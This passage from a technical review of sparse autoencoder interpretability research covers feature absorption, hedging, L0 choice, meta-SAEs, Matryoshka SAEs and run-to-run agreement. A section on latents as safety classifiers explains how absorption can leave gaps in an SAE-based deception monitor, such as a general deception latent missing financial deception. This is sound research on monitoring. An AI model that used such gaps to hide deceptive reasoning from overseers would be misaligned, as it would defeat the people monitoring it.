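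Another approach takes its directions from the model's weights. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) breaks attention scores into contributions from these directions. In a small artificial model, a few of them accounted for the score only when the relevant features were present. In Pythia, on a prompt from the indirect-object task, the scores generally depended on fewer directions at the end of training than at the start. These results are encouraging for reading attention patterns without training an SAE, but one prompt is weak evidence about language models in general.

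Luger and colleagues bring back learned features, using a dictionary of 10 million to explain attention scores in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a poem, one head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". They explain this as a match between a query feature for an "ee" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after such a sound, which is induction on sounds instead of tokens.

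Luger and colleagues studied an attention head that compares places. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one did not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. Its behaviour on ordinary text was much less consistent. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", partly because an earlier head had placed features for Zambia there. The attention pattern alone did not reveal this cause, and even after tracing it, the researchers believe they have explained only part of what the head does.

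## Feature splitting and feature absorption

The features an SAE's latents respond to depend partly on how many latents it has. Where a small SAE has one latent for mathematics, a larger one may have separate latents for algebra and geometry. Bricken and colleagues described this pattern in 2023 and called it feature splitting. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues at LASR Labs identified a form that is harder to notice, which they named feature absorption. A general latent remains and looks easy to interpret, but it fails to fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent already supplies the general latent's direction there. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested.

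### One letter, two latents

The team studied the first letter of words because it is easy to check for any word. Gemma 2 2B usually names this letter correctly after a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". The researchers recorded the residual stream at the word's token, using only single-token words. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. Then they searched the Gemma Scope SAEs for latents that detected first letters as the probes did.

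For each letter, one latent or a few stood out. In a layer 0 SAE with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 105, the letter L had two, latent 7112, which fires on tokens that begin with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657, which fires on those that begin with a capital. This kind of split does little harm, since both latents are easy to find and describe. The finer distinction is also useful for some purposes.

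To detect splits automatically, the team used F1, a score that combines two others. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 60% of the L words were lower-case, a perfect lower-case latent would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. Adding the capital-letter latent would raise the F1 to 1.

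The test uses probes limited to k latents, called k-sparse probes. The researchers first trained a probe on all latents with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero. They then kept the k latents with the largest weights and trained an ordinary probe on those alone. If going from k latents to k + 1 raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted the extra latent as part of a split. For L, the second latent added about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01. For N, which had not split, each additional latent added less than 0.01. Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

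Splitting can cause trouble when no latent for the general property remains. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. If the model's behaviour depends on punctuation in general, a researcher would have to combine those latents to see this.

### The word that latent 6510 misses

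Latent 6510 belongs to a layer 3 SAE with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 59. It fires on most words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81 as a classifier for them. But it does not fire on "short", even though a probe classifies that word correctly and the model can name its first letter. Instead, latent 1085 fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", so its examples make it look like a latent for that one word.

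Latent 1085 also carries information about spelling. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). This is about a fifth of the value for latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this component. They set each latent to zero in turn and measured the model's score for the right letter minus its average score for the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE would not itself change the model's output. Removing latent 1085 lowered the difference by more than 6, while the effects of all other latents were well below 0.5. After they took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the latent no longer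 had a significant effect. On this word, then, the model uses first-letter information carried by a latent that seems unrelated to first letters.

The researchers also tried to change the letter that the model names. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and gave the latent for a different letter its usual strength. On average, edits to the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, often produced the new letter, but the effect varied widely between words, with some changing completely and others not at all. Absorption would explain at least some of the failures, because setting a latent to zero has no effect on a word where it was not firing.

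### Why training favours absorption

To find the cause, the team trained a small SAE on artificial data with known features. The data had four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, each with strength 1 when present. The first occurred in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly.

The researchers then made the second feature occur only together with the first, still in 5% of inputs. This made the first feature a parent and the second its child, just as every "short" is also a word that begins with S. The SAE now learned a parent latent that did not fire when the child feature was present, and a child latent whose decoder direction combined both features. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

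For example, suppose the parent feature points along (1, 0) and the child feature along (0, 1), so an input with both is (1, 1). If each feature has its own latent, both latents fire at strength 1 on this input, giving two active latents and an L1 penalty of 2.

With absorption, the child latent's decoder direction is (0.71, 0.71), which has length one. When this latent fires alone at strength 1.41, it gives 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1), again a perfect reconstruction. The number of active latents falls from 2 to 1, and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1.41. The parent latent has to stay off, which it does if its encoder row is (1, −1), because that row gives 1 − 1 = 0 when both features are present. The row still gives 1 when only the parent feature is present.

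Absorption changes nothing for the 20% of inputs that contain only the parent feature. Averaged over all inputs, the two latents have an L1 penalty of 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 without absorption and 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 with it. Since the reconstruction is perfect in both cases, the training loss is lower with absorption.

Chanin and colleagues also prove this for a range of intermediate solutions. They use a number δ between 0 and 1 for the degree of absorption. With p for the parent's direction and c for the child's, the latents are:

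parent latent: encoder p − δc, decoder p

child latent: encoder c, decoder c + δp

On an input with both features, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + c + δp = p + c, which is exact for every δ. If a share s of inputs contains both features and a share t contains only the parent, the average L1 cost is

s(2 − δ) + t

This falls steadily as δ rises, so the loss is lowest at full absorption.

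In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer than 1, so absorption lowers the sparsity penalty more than it would in an SAE with directions of fixed length. At full absorption, the penalty for an input with both features falls to 1 in the proof, compared with 1.41 in the calculation above. The conclusion still holds with fixed lengths, because the penalty for such an input is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also decreases throughout the range from δ = 0 to δ = 1.

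The more important assumptions are that the features are perpendicular and always equally strong, and that the child never occurs without the parent. The proof also compares only solutions of this one form. It shows that absorption lowers the loss, but not that training will always produce it.

Further toy experiments relaxed these assumptions. When the parent feature's strength varied, the parent latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the child latent, which the researchers call partial absorption. With both features at strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22. When the parent feature's strength was 0.75, the parent latent did not fire at all. The child latent's fixed direction cannot represent every ratio of parent to child, so the parent latent supplies a small correction.

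A weaker form of absorption appeared when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent latent then fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. The team also found absorption without an L1 penalty, in a batch TopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs. Using one latent for two features lets another latent fire, which improves the reconstruction.

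### Measuring the absorption rate

In a real model nobody knows the true features, so the researchers used the probes as a reference. For each letter, their procedure was as follows:

1. Find the main latents for the letter with a k-sparse probe, including any that result from a split.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
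3. Estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer, using integrated gradients, a faster approximation to removing the latents one by one.
4. Count the word as a case of absorption if removing one latent would hurt the answer most, by a margin of at least 1.0 over the next, and if this latent's cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words beginning with that letter that the linear probe gets right. Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that begin with S, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those meet both conditions. The absorption rate is then 6%. The other 90 misses may have other causes or be absorption that the test is too strict to count.

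Chanin and colleagues applied this to the Gemma Scope SAEs. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, though rates varied a lot between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. The effect of width makes sense because a wider SAE has room for more latents as specific as the one for "short", and each of these can absorb a more general feature. The team also found absorption in L1-penalized SAEs they trained on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs they trained on Llama.

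The results for Gemma 2 2B stop at layer 17, counting from 0, although the model has 26 layers. At around layer 18, attention heads copy the first-letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. After that layer, removing a latent at the word has little effect because the information has already been copied. The researchers expect that absorption also occurs in later layers, but this test can't detect it there.

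The team chose the 1.0 margin, the 0.025 cosine threshold and the 0.03 threshold for splits by looking through the data by hand. It says that margins from 0.5 to 3.0, cosine thresholds up to 0.05 and split thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05 should work about as well. The existence of absorption is therefore fairly certain, but the exact rates are less so. They are probably too low, since the test excludes cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where a main latent still fires weakly.

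The choice of task is a more serious limitation. Every token has a fixed first letter, so whenever a latent for a single word is active, the feature for that word's first letter also applies. Most properties of interest are not tied so strictly to particular words, and absorption could be weaker or only partial for them.

Some later measures are less restrictive. The absorption paper suggests replacing the removal test with a calculation of how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies, which would work in every layer. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a test of this kind and applies it to families of concepts as well as first letters. The test counts full absorption when the main latents are off and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.025.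 SAEBench, a set of tests described in a later section, also includes an absorption score. Without the removal test, however, a high score does not show that the model uses the absorbed direction.

The term has also acquired a second meaning. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for an SAE that represents several children by their shared parent direction, such as apple, banana and pear by a direction for fruit. Suppose k children are present, each differing from the parent by a component of length α, and every active latent costs λ. Separate latents cost λk. A single parent latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

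λ > α²k / (k − 1)

When one child is present, as with the word "short", k − 1 is zero, so no value of λ is high enough. The formula does not predict the kind of absorption that the LASR Labs team found.

### Correlated features in narrow SAEs

Using a narrower SAE might reduce absorption, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, a MATS project, found that it leads to a different problem, which they call feature hedging. When an SAE has too few latents for all the features, a latent for one feature also picks up part of other features correlated with it.

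Their simplest example is an SAE with a single latent and two features, again a parent at (1, 0) and a child at (0, 1). Suppose 30% of inputs contain only the parent and 10% contain both. A latent that points exactly along the parent reconstructs the first group perfectly but leaves a squared error of 1 on the second, for an average of 0.10. Turning the latent slightly towards the child, to about (0.97, 0.24), adds an error of 0.06 on the first group but lowers the error on the second to a little over 0.5. The average falls to about 0.07, so the mixture has a lower loss than the latent that represents the parent correctly.

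A stronger L1 penalty doesn't help in this case, because the child never occurs without its parent, so adding it to the latent doesn't make the latent fire more often. When two features tend to exclude each other, the latent picks up a negative amount of the feature that has no latent of its own, and a stronger penalty again doesn't help. A stronger penalty can prevent mixing when the features have a weak positive correlation. An SAE with enough latents for both features learned them correctly in these toy cases of simple correlation.

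The two problems differ in several ways:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other, at least nearly always | Any correlation |
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| In a wider SAE | More severe | Less severe |
| Effect on the parent latent | Changes the encoder but not the decoder | Changes both in the same way |

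The researchers used the last difference to look for hedging in real models. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAEs on the same text. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions had shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along random directions.

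Among Gemma SAEs with widths from 128 to 65,536, measured hedging was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below, but even the widest SAEs had some. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE of width 8,192 came to fire on links to CSS files in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. This fits the idea that a general latent had been carrying part of a more specific feature.

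Changing the width therefore trades one problem for the other. Matryoshka SAEs, covered in the next section, face a similar trade-off because they reduce absorption by making small groups of latents reconstruct the input on their own, and each group is in effect a narrow SAE.

### When L0 is too low

An SAE can also have enough latents but use too few of them at once. Researchers had generally treated L0, the average number of latents active per input, as a matter of preference, since lower values give simpler descriptions and higher values give better reconstructions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE below it learns the wrong features. MATS supported this work as well.

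The smallest test used five features, with two present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved the SAE away from the correct solution even when it started there. Each latent took on part of a correlated feature, with a negative sign where the correlation was negative. The cause resembles hedging. When too few latents may fire, each one reconstructs more of the input if it also includes part of the features that usually occur with its own.

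A larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, showed that reconstruction error can be misleading. At an L0 of 5, a trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features as its latents had an error of 4.88. Comparing SAEs by reconstruction error at equal sparsity was common practice, and here it would have led to rejecting the correct one. At an L0 of 18, the trained SAE still learned many correct latents, but at 5 every latent mixed features. Starting training with a high L0 and lowering it to 11 worked, but starting with a low L0 and raising it did not fully correct the latents.

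The correct L0 is unknown in real models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that share parts of the same features should have more similar decoder directions, and in the toy data the average was lowest at the true L0.

They tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with SAEs of width 32,768. As L0 fell below about 200, the average similarity rose sharply. K-sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks also did best at an L0 of around 200. Many SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100, which would mean that much of the published work used SAEs that were too sparse.

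The figure of 200 is less certain than the claim that L0 can be too low. In one of Gemma's layers, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0, and it didn't match probe performance perfectly, especially at high L0. The authors recommend the measure mainly for ruling out bad L0 values. They also suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some latents in an SAE and too low for others.

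The absorption paper found the best single latents for first letters at lower L0 values, around 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. These were averages, and for rare letters such as Z the best L0 was the lowest one tested. The best L0 may well differ between a single latent for one letter and a probe that combines several latents. Both papers still give reasons to avoid a very low L0, which increases absorption and mixes correlated features.

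### Latents as safety classifiers

Chanin and colleagues name bias and deception as cases where absorption would matter, because a latent used as a safety monitor has to catch every instance. Suppose an SAE has one latent for deception in general and another for false claims about money. If the second latent absorbs the general deception feature, the general latent will miss false claims about money.

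Reading the examples that activate the general latent most strongly would not reveal the gap, because the latent fires on all of them. Finding the gap requires examples of deception on which the latent fails to fire. Anyone with enough labelled examples to search for such gaps systematically could also use those examples to train a probe.

Adding the latent for financial deception to the monitor would close that gap, but there could be many others. In the first-letter task, the missing information was spread over latents for individual words, and no SAE latent matched the probes on average. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 had the reverse. A developer who wanted fewer missed cases would therefore have to accept more false alarms. The paper did not test deception, so it does not show how common absorption is there.

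*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), also supported by MATS, compared latents with probes on artificial data where every feature is known. The data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features are arranged in hierarchies, and there are some further correlations. The best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes. As in Gemma, a higher L0 improved recall but reduced precision.

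The SAEs fell short even though every feature in the artificial data is a direction. This weakens the defence that SAEs fail on language models because some features there are not simple directions. The comparison favours the probes, which had labels for each feature, while the SAEs had no labels and only 4,096 latents for four times as many features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose that width because they assumed that SAEs for real language models also have fewer latents than the model has features.

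## Whether latents are complete and basic units

Research on absorption assumes that a model has a set of true features, which an SAE may represent well or badly. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a wide enough SAE might find them all. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that researchers hoped a complete list would let them check safety claims, such as that a model never lies.

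Three MATS fellows, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and Michael Pearce, tested this hope in 2024. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024), an early report from the streams of Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda, covered part of this work in August. The full paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (no rival set would do as well), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). It introduces one test for completeness and another for atomicity.

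### Moving latents between SAEs

SAE stitching tests completeness by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum over its latents, so a researcher can add a latent from another SAE without retraining. The latent keeps its own encoder and adds its usual direction to the sum. The researcher then checks whether the reconstruction error falls or rises.

Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and a small SAE represents it with one latent along (1, 0), firing at strength 2. The reconstruction is (2, 0) and the squared error is 1. If the researcher adds a latent along (0, 1) that fires at strength 1, the reconstruction becomes (2, 1) and the error falls to 0. Leask and colleagues call this a novel latent, because it supplies information the small SAE lacked. If the added latent instead points along (1, 0) and fires at strength 2, the reconstruction becomes (4,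 0) and the error rises to 5, because the sum counts the same information twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it helps only if it replaces the latent it duplicates.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the team instead compared each latent in the larger SAE with the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. They classed the latent as novel if the cosine similarity was below 0.7. They chose this threshold after inserting latents one at a time and finding that those below it tended to reduce the error.

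The team trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small at layer 8, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel compared with the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fires, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

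Chance differences between training runs can't explain so many novel latents, because 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold when the team compared SAEs of the same width.

The team transferred the remaining latents by linking every pair with a similarity above 0.7 and swapping each connected group as a whole. They moved gradually from a width of 768 to 12,288 by first adding novel latents and then swapping groups. The swaps lowered L0 on average, so the larger SAEs represented much the same information with fewer active latents. The paper's main text reports that swaps improved reconstruction on average, but an appendix caption states that they generally made it worse.

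The method also worked on two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with widths of 16,384 and 32,768, but the team had to lower the threshold to 0.4. The share of latents that count as novel therefore depends on a threshold that differs between models.

These results show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. They don't rule out a complete SAE at some greater width, and Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. In GPT-2 Small, the error kept falling with each doubling of width, from 1.33 at 24,576 latents to 1.21 and then 1.14, with no sign of an end point. That improvement may have come partly from finer versions of existing latents.

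Stitching also revealed latents in the larger SAE that resembled several latents in the smaller one. The paper illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one per colour and one per shape, and activate two for a blue square. A larger SAE can give each of the nine combinations its own latent, so that only one activates. The larger SAE is sparser, but it has no separate latent for blue.

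### Taking apart a latent for Einstein

To test whether latents are atomic, the team trained meta-SAEs, which take the decoder directions of an existing SAE as input instead of a model's activations. A meta-SAE approximates each direction as a sum of a few directions from a smaller dictionary, whose units are called meta-latents.

The team trained the meta-SAE on the directions of the 49,152 latents in the GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them per direction. In the best-known example, it broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. It broke down a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

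To check whether such decompositions made sense in general, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five descriptions. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. But the four wrong answers described random latents, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

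On average, the meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, far more than chance would produce, so the latents clearly share components. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would explain about 5% of another random direction, and training would improve on this only somewhat.

The other 45% makes the Einstein example harder to interpret. Suppose that "scientist" points along (1, 0, 0), "German" along (0, 1, 0) and the Einstein latent along (0.60, 0.50, 0.62). The first two explain 0.60² + 0.50² = 61% of the Einstein direction. The third number could be noise or what distinguishes Einstein from other German scientists. Apart from the initial letter, the published list of meta-latents would fit Max Planck fairly well. The model might therefore have a basic feature for Einstein and also activate "scientist"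 and "German" whenever he comes up. An SAE could combine all three in one latent, because one active latent is sparser than three.

A decomposition also doesn't show which units are more basic. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with a width of 3,072, so in effect the team had described a large SAE's latents in terms of a small one's. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead described a small SAE's latent as a mixture of a large one's. The latent, from an SAE of width 4,096, fired on the word "transform" but also on a question about Autobots, the robots of the Transformers films. The mixture consisted of latents from an SAE of width 131,072, including one for the film series and one for electrical transformers.

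Peng and colleagues also write out an identity that shows how correlation leaves directions undetermined. Let p be the direction of a parent feature, such as German, with strength x, and let c be the direction of a child feature that occurs only with the parent, with strength y. For any λ of zero or more,

xp + yc = (x + λy)p + y(c − λp)

Both sides give the same reconstruction, and the same two latents fire on the same inputs. Only the child's direction differs, by λ times the parent's direction. Reconstruction and L0 therefore don't determine how much "German" belongs in the direction for Einstein.

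Meta-SAEs show that the directions in a wide SAE overlap in ways people can often interpret, which is enough to reject the idea that each latent is an independent unit. Showing that the model represents Einstein by combining the listed parts would take an intervention like the one on the word "short", where removing the first-letter component from a latent changed the latent's effect on the model.

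### Nested dictionaries

If sparsity pushes SAEs to merge and absorb features, a different training loss might prevent it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, with Nanda as last author, tried this with nested dictionaries in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The acknowledgements list funding from Lightspeed Grants and AI Safety Support but no fellowship.

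A Matryoshka SAE has a single list of latents, but training evaluates it at several lengths. For Gemma 2 2B, the lengths were the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and then all 65,536. Each of these groups has to reconstruct the activation a without help from later latents:

loss = ‖a − â₁‖² + ‖a − â₂‖² + … + ‖a − âₙ‖² + α L_aux

Here âᵢ is the reconstruction from the i-th group, and L_aux is a standard extra term that revives dead latents. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions and the last 34,816 to only one. Early latents therefore must be useful on many kinds of text, while later ones can specialise.

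The parent and child features from the previous section show why this discourages absorption. The parent points along (1, 0) and the child along (0, 1), so an input with both is (1, 1). Suppose the first group contains only the parent latent and the second contains both. If the parent latent fires, the first group returns (1, 0), with an error of 1, and the second is exact. If the child latent has absorbed the parent, the parent latent stays off and the first group returns (0, 0), with an error of 2. The second group is still exact, so ordinary training would not penalize absorption, but the nested loss is higher by 1.

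The SAEs for Gemma used an activation rule called BatchTopK, which Leask and colleagues introduced to train their meta-SAEs. TopK keeps the k strongest latents on every input, even though some inputs need more latents than others. BatchTopK instead keeps the n × k strongest activations across a batch of n inputs. For example, suppose k = 2 and the latent strengths are 5, 4 and 3 on one input and 2, 1 and 0.5 on another. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 2 and 1 from the second, while BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 from the first and only 2 from the second. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one text no longer depends on the rest of its batch. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), BatchTopK gave better reconstructions than TopK on Gemma 2 2B at every k tested. However, it beat JumpReLU only at k = 16 when measured by its effect on the model's loss.

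Bussmann and colleagues first tried nested training on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. An ordinary SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. They then studied a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one that still fired on the name.

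On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary SAE needed three.

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activations slightly less well than the ordinary SAE, explaining 70% of their variance rather than 72%. When Bussmann and colleagues put the reconstructions back into the model, the losses were similar at higher L0 values. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. In a shorter experiment, they weighted each group in proportion to the number of latents it added, which removed the gap in the model's loss but increased absorption.

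The latents were still not atomic by the earlier paper's standard. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in Matryoshka decoder directions, compared with 55% for an ordinary SAE of the same width. Nested training also showed no clear advantage on models trained to play board games, where researchers know which features to look for, and it did slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the chess model's 512-dimensional activation vectors may be too small for an L0 of 150 or more. That is plausible, but the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs still comes mostly from Gemma and from tasks close to the problem they were meant to fix. Matryoshka SAEs also face the trade-off with hedging described earlier.

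### Agreement between separately trained SAEs

According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nested training doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in every training run or at every sparsity level. The simplest test of whether latents recur is to train an SAE twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets its initial weights.

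Paulo and Belrose, of EleutherAI, did this for SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

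A single SAE training run misses features that another run would find. In one comparison, only 42% of the latents were shared between runs, and with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 on a scale up to 1, although its similarity to the latent it was paired with was only 0.10.

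Agreement fell as the SAEs got wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a very small SAE, with 15 latents, matched at 93.3% across five seeds. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK SAEs. These differences help explain the 94% overlap that Leask and colleagues found on GPT-2 Small, where they trained their SAEs with a sparsity penalty and included many narrow ones.

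The apparent size of the disagreement also depends on the measure. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to treat agreement between runs as a goal, reports a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. This score is a mean correlation between paired dictionaries, so it doesn't mean that 80% of the latents were the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that often fewer than 50% of latents reappear when the seed changes, and recommends reporting this share alongside reconstruction loss.

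Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed picture so far. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and checked how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. A match required a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in about 75%. Results for several kinds of SAE were as follows:

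| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older ReLU design is the most consistent but reconstructs activations least accurately. Training TopK SAEs for longer made their latents more stable, but the improvement had levelled off by 10 billion tokens, with about 8% of latents still unstable.

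Unstable latents mattered less than one would expect from their number. They fired less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often referred to word fragments or punctuation. To allow for the difference in firing rates, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more.

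The individual directions of the unstable latents changed between runs, but together the latents covered much the same part of the activation space each time. Different runs may produce different sets of directions for the same part of the space, just as positions on a flat map can be described with different pairs of axes. The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation could work, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent in a real model.

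A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues supports using agreement as a check on SAEs. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of stable latents collapsed. Autointerp scores could still be high, so a convincing description doesn't show that a latent reflects something the model learned.

Peng and colleagues make the best case for a single underlying set of features. They assume that each activation is a sum of at most K directions out of M. They prove that if every combination of K features occurs, at freely varying strengths, no other exact dictionary of this kind can use fewer than K directions per input. A dictionary with fewer than M directions in total would need at least 2K on some inputs. In the example of coloured shapes, some combinations never occur, since nothing is both red and blue, so one latent per combination can be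 sparser there.

They also prove that SAEs too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones if L0 is suitable. Larger SAEs should then keep those latents and add rarer ones. To test this, they trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents at a width of 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% of directions from principal component analysis.

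Their theory also predicts that general latents lost to splitting should return in wider SAEs. One latent for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of the "ab" cases at a width of 512, but its closest counterpart at 2,048 fired on only 24%. The general latent recovered at much larger widths. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the narrower SAEs use as many active latents as the widest ones. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too low an L0 produces the wrong latents, and it suggests that some of the splitting in earlier work came from the choice of settings.

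These results weaken the claim that SAEs of different sizes only divide up the same space in different ways. But Peng and colleagues tested embedding models, whereas most SAE research uses token-by-token activations. Their guarantee also covers only features that are common compared with everything the SAE leaves out. Separately trained SAEs disagree most on rare latents, and someone checking a model for an unusual kind of deception would probably be looking for a rare feature.

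## How fellows measured the quality of sparse autoencoders

Researchers cannot check an SAE's latents against a list of the features a language model uses, because no such list exists. They usually measure reconstruction at a given L0 instead, but the toy experiments on L0 showed that this can favour the wrong SAE. During 2024, several groups, some of them in MATS, looked for tests that better measured what people wanted from an SAE.

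### Chess and Othello

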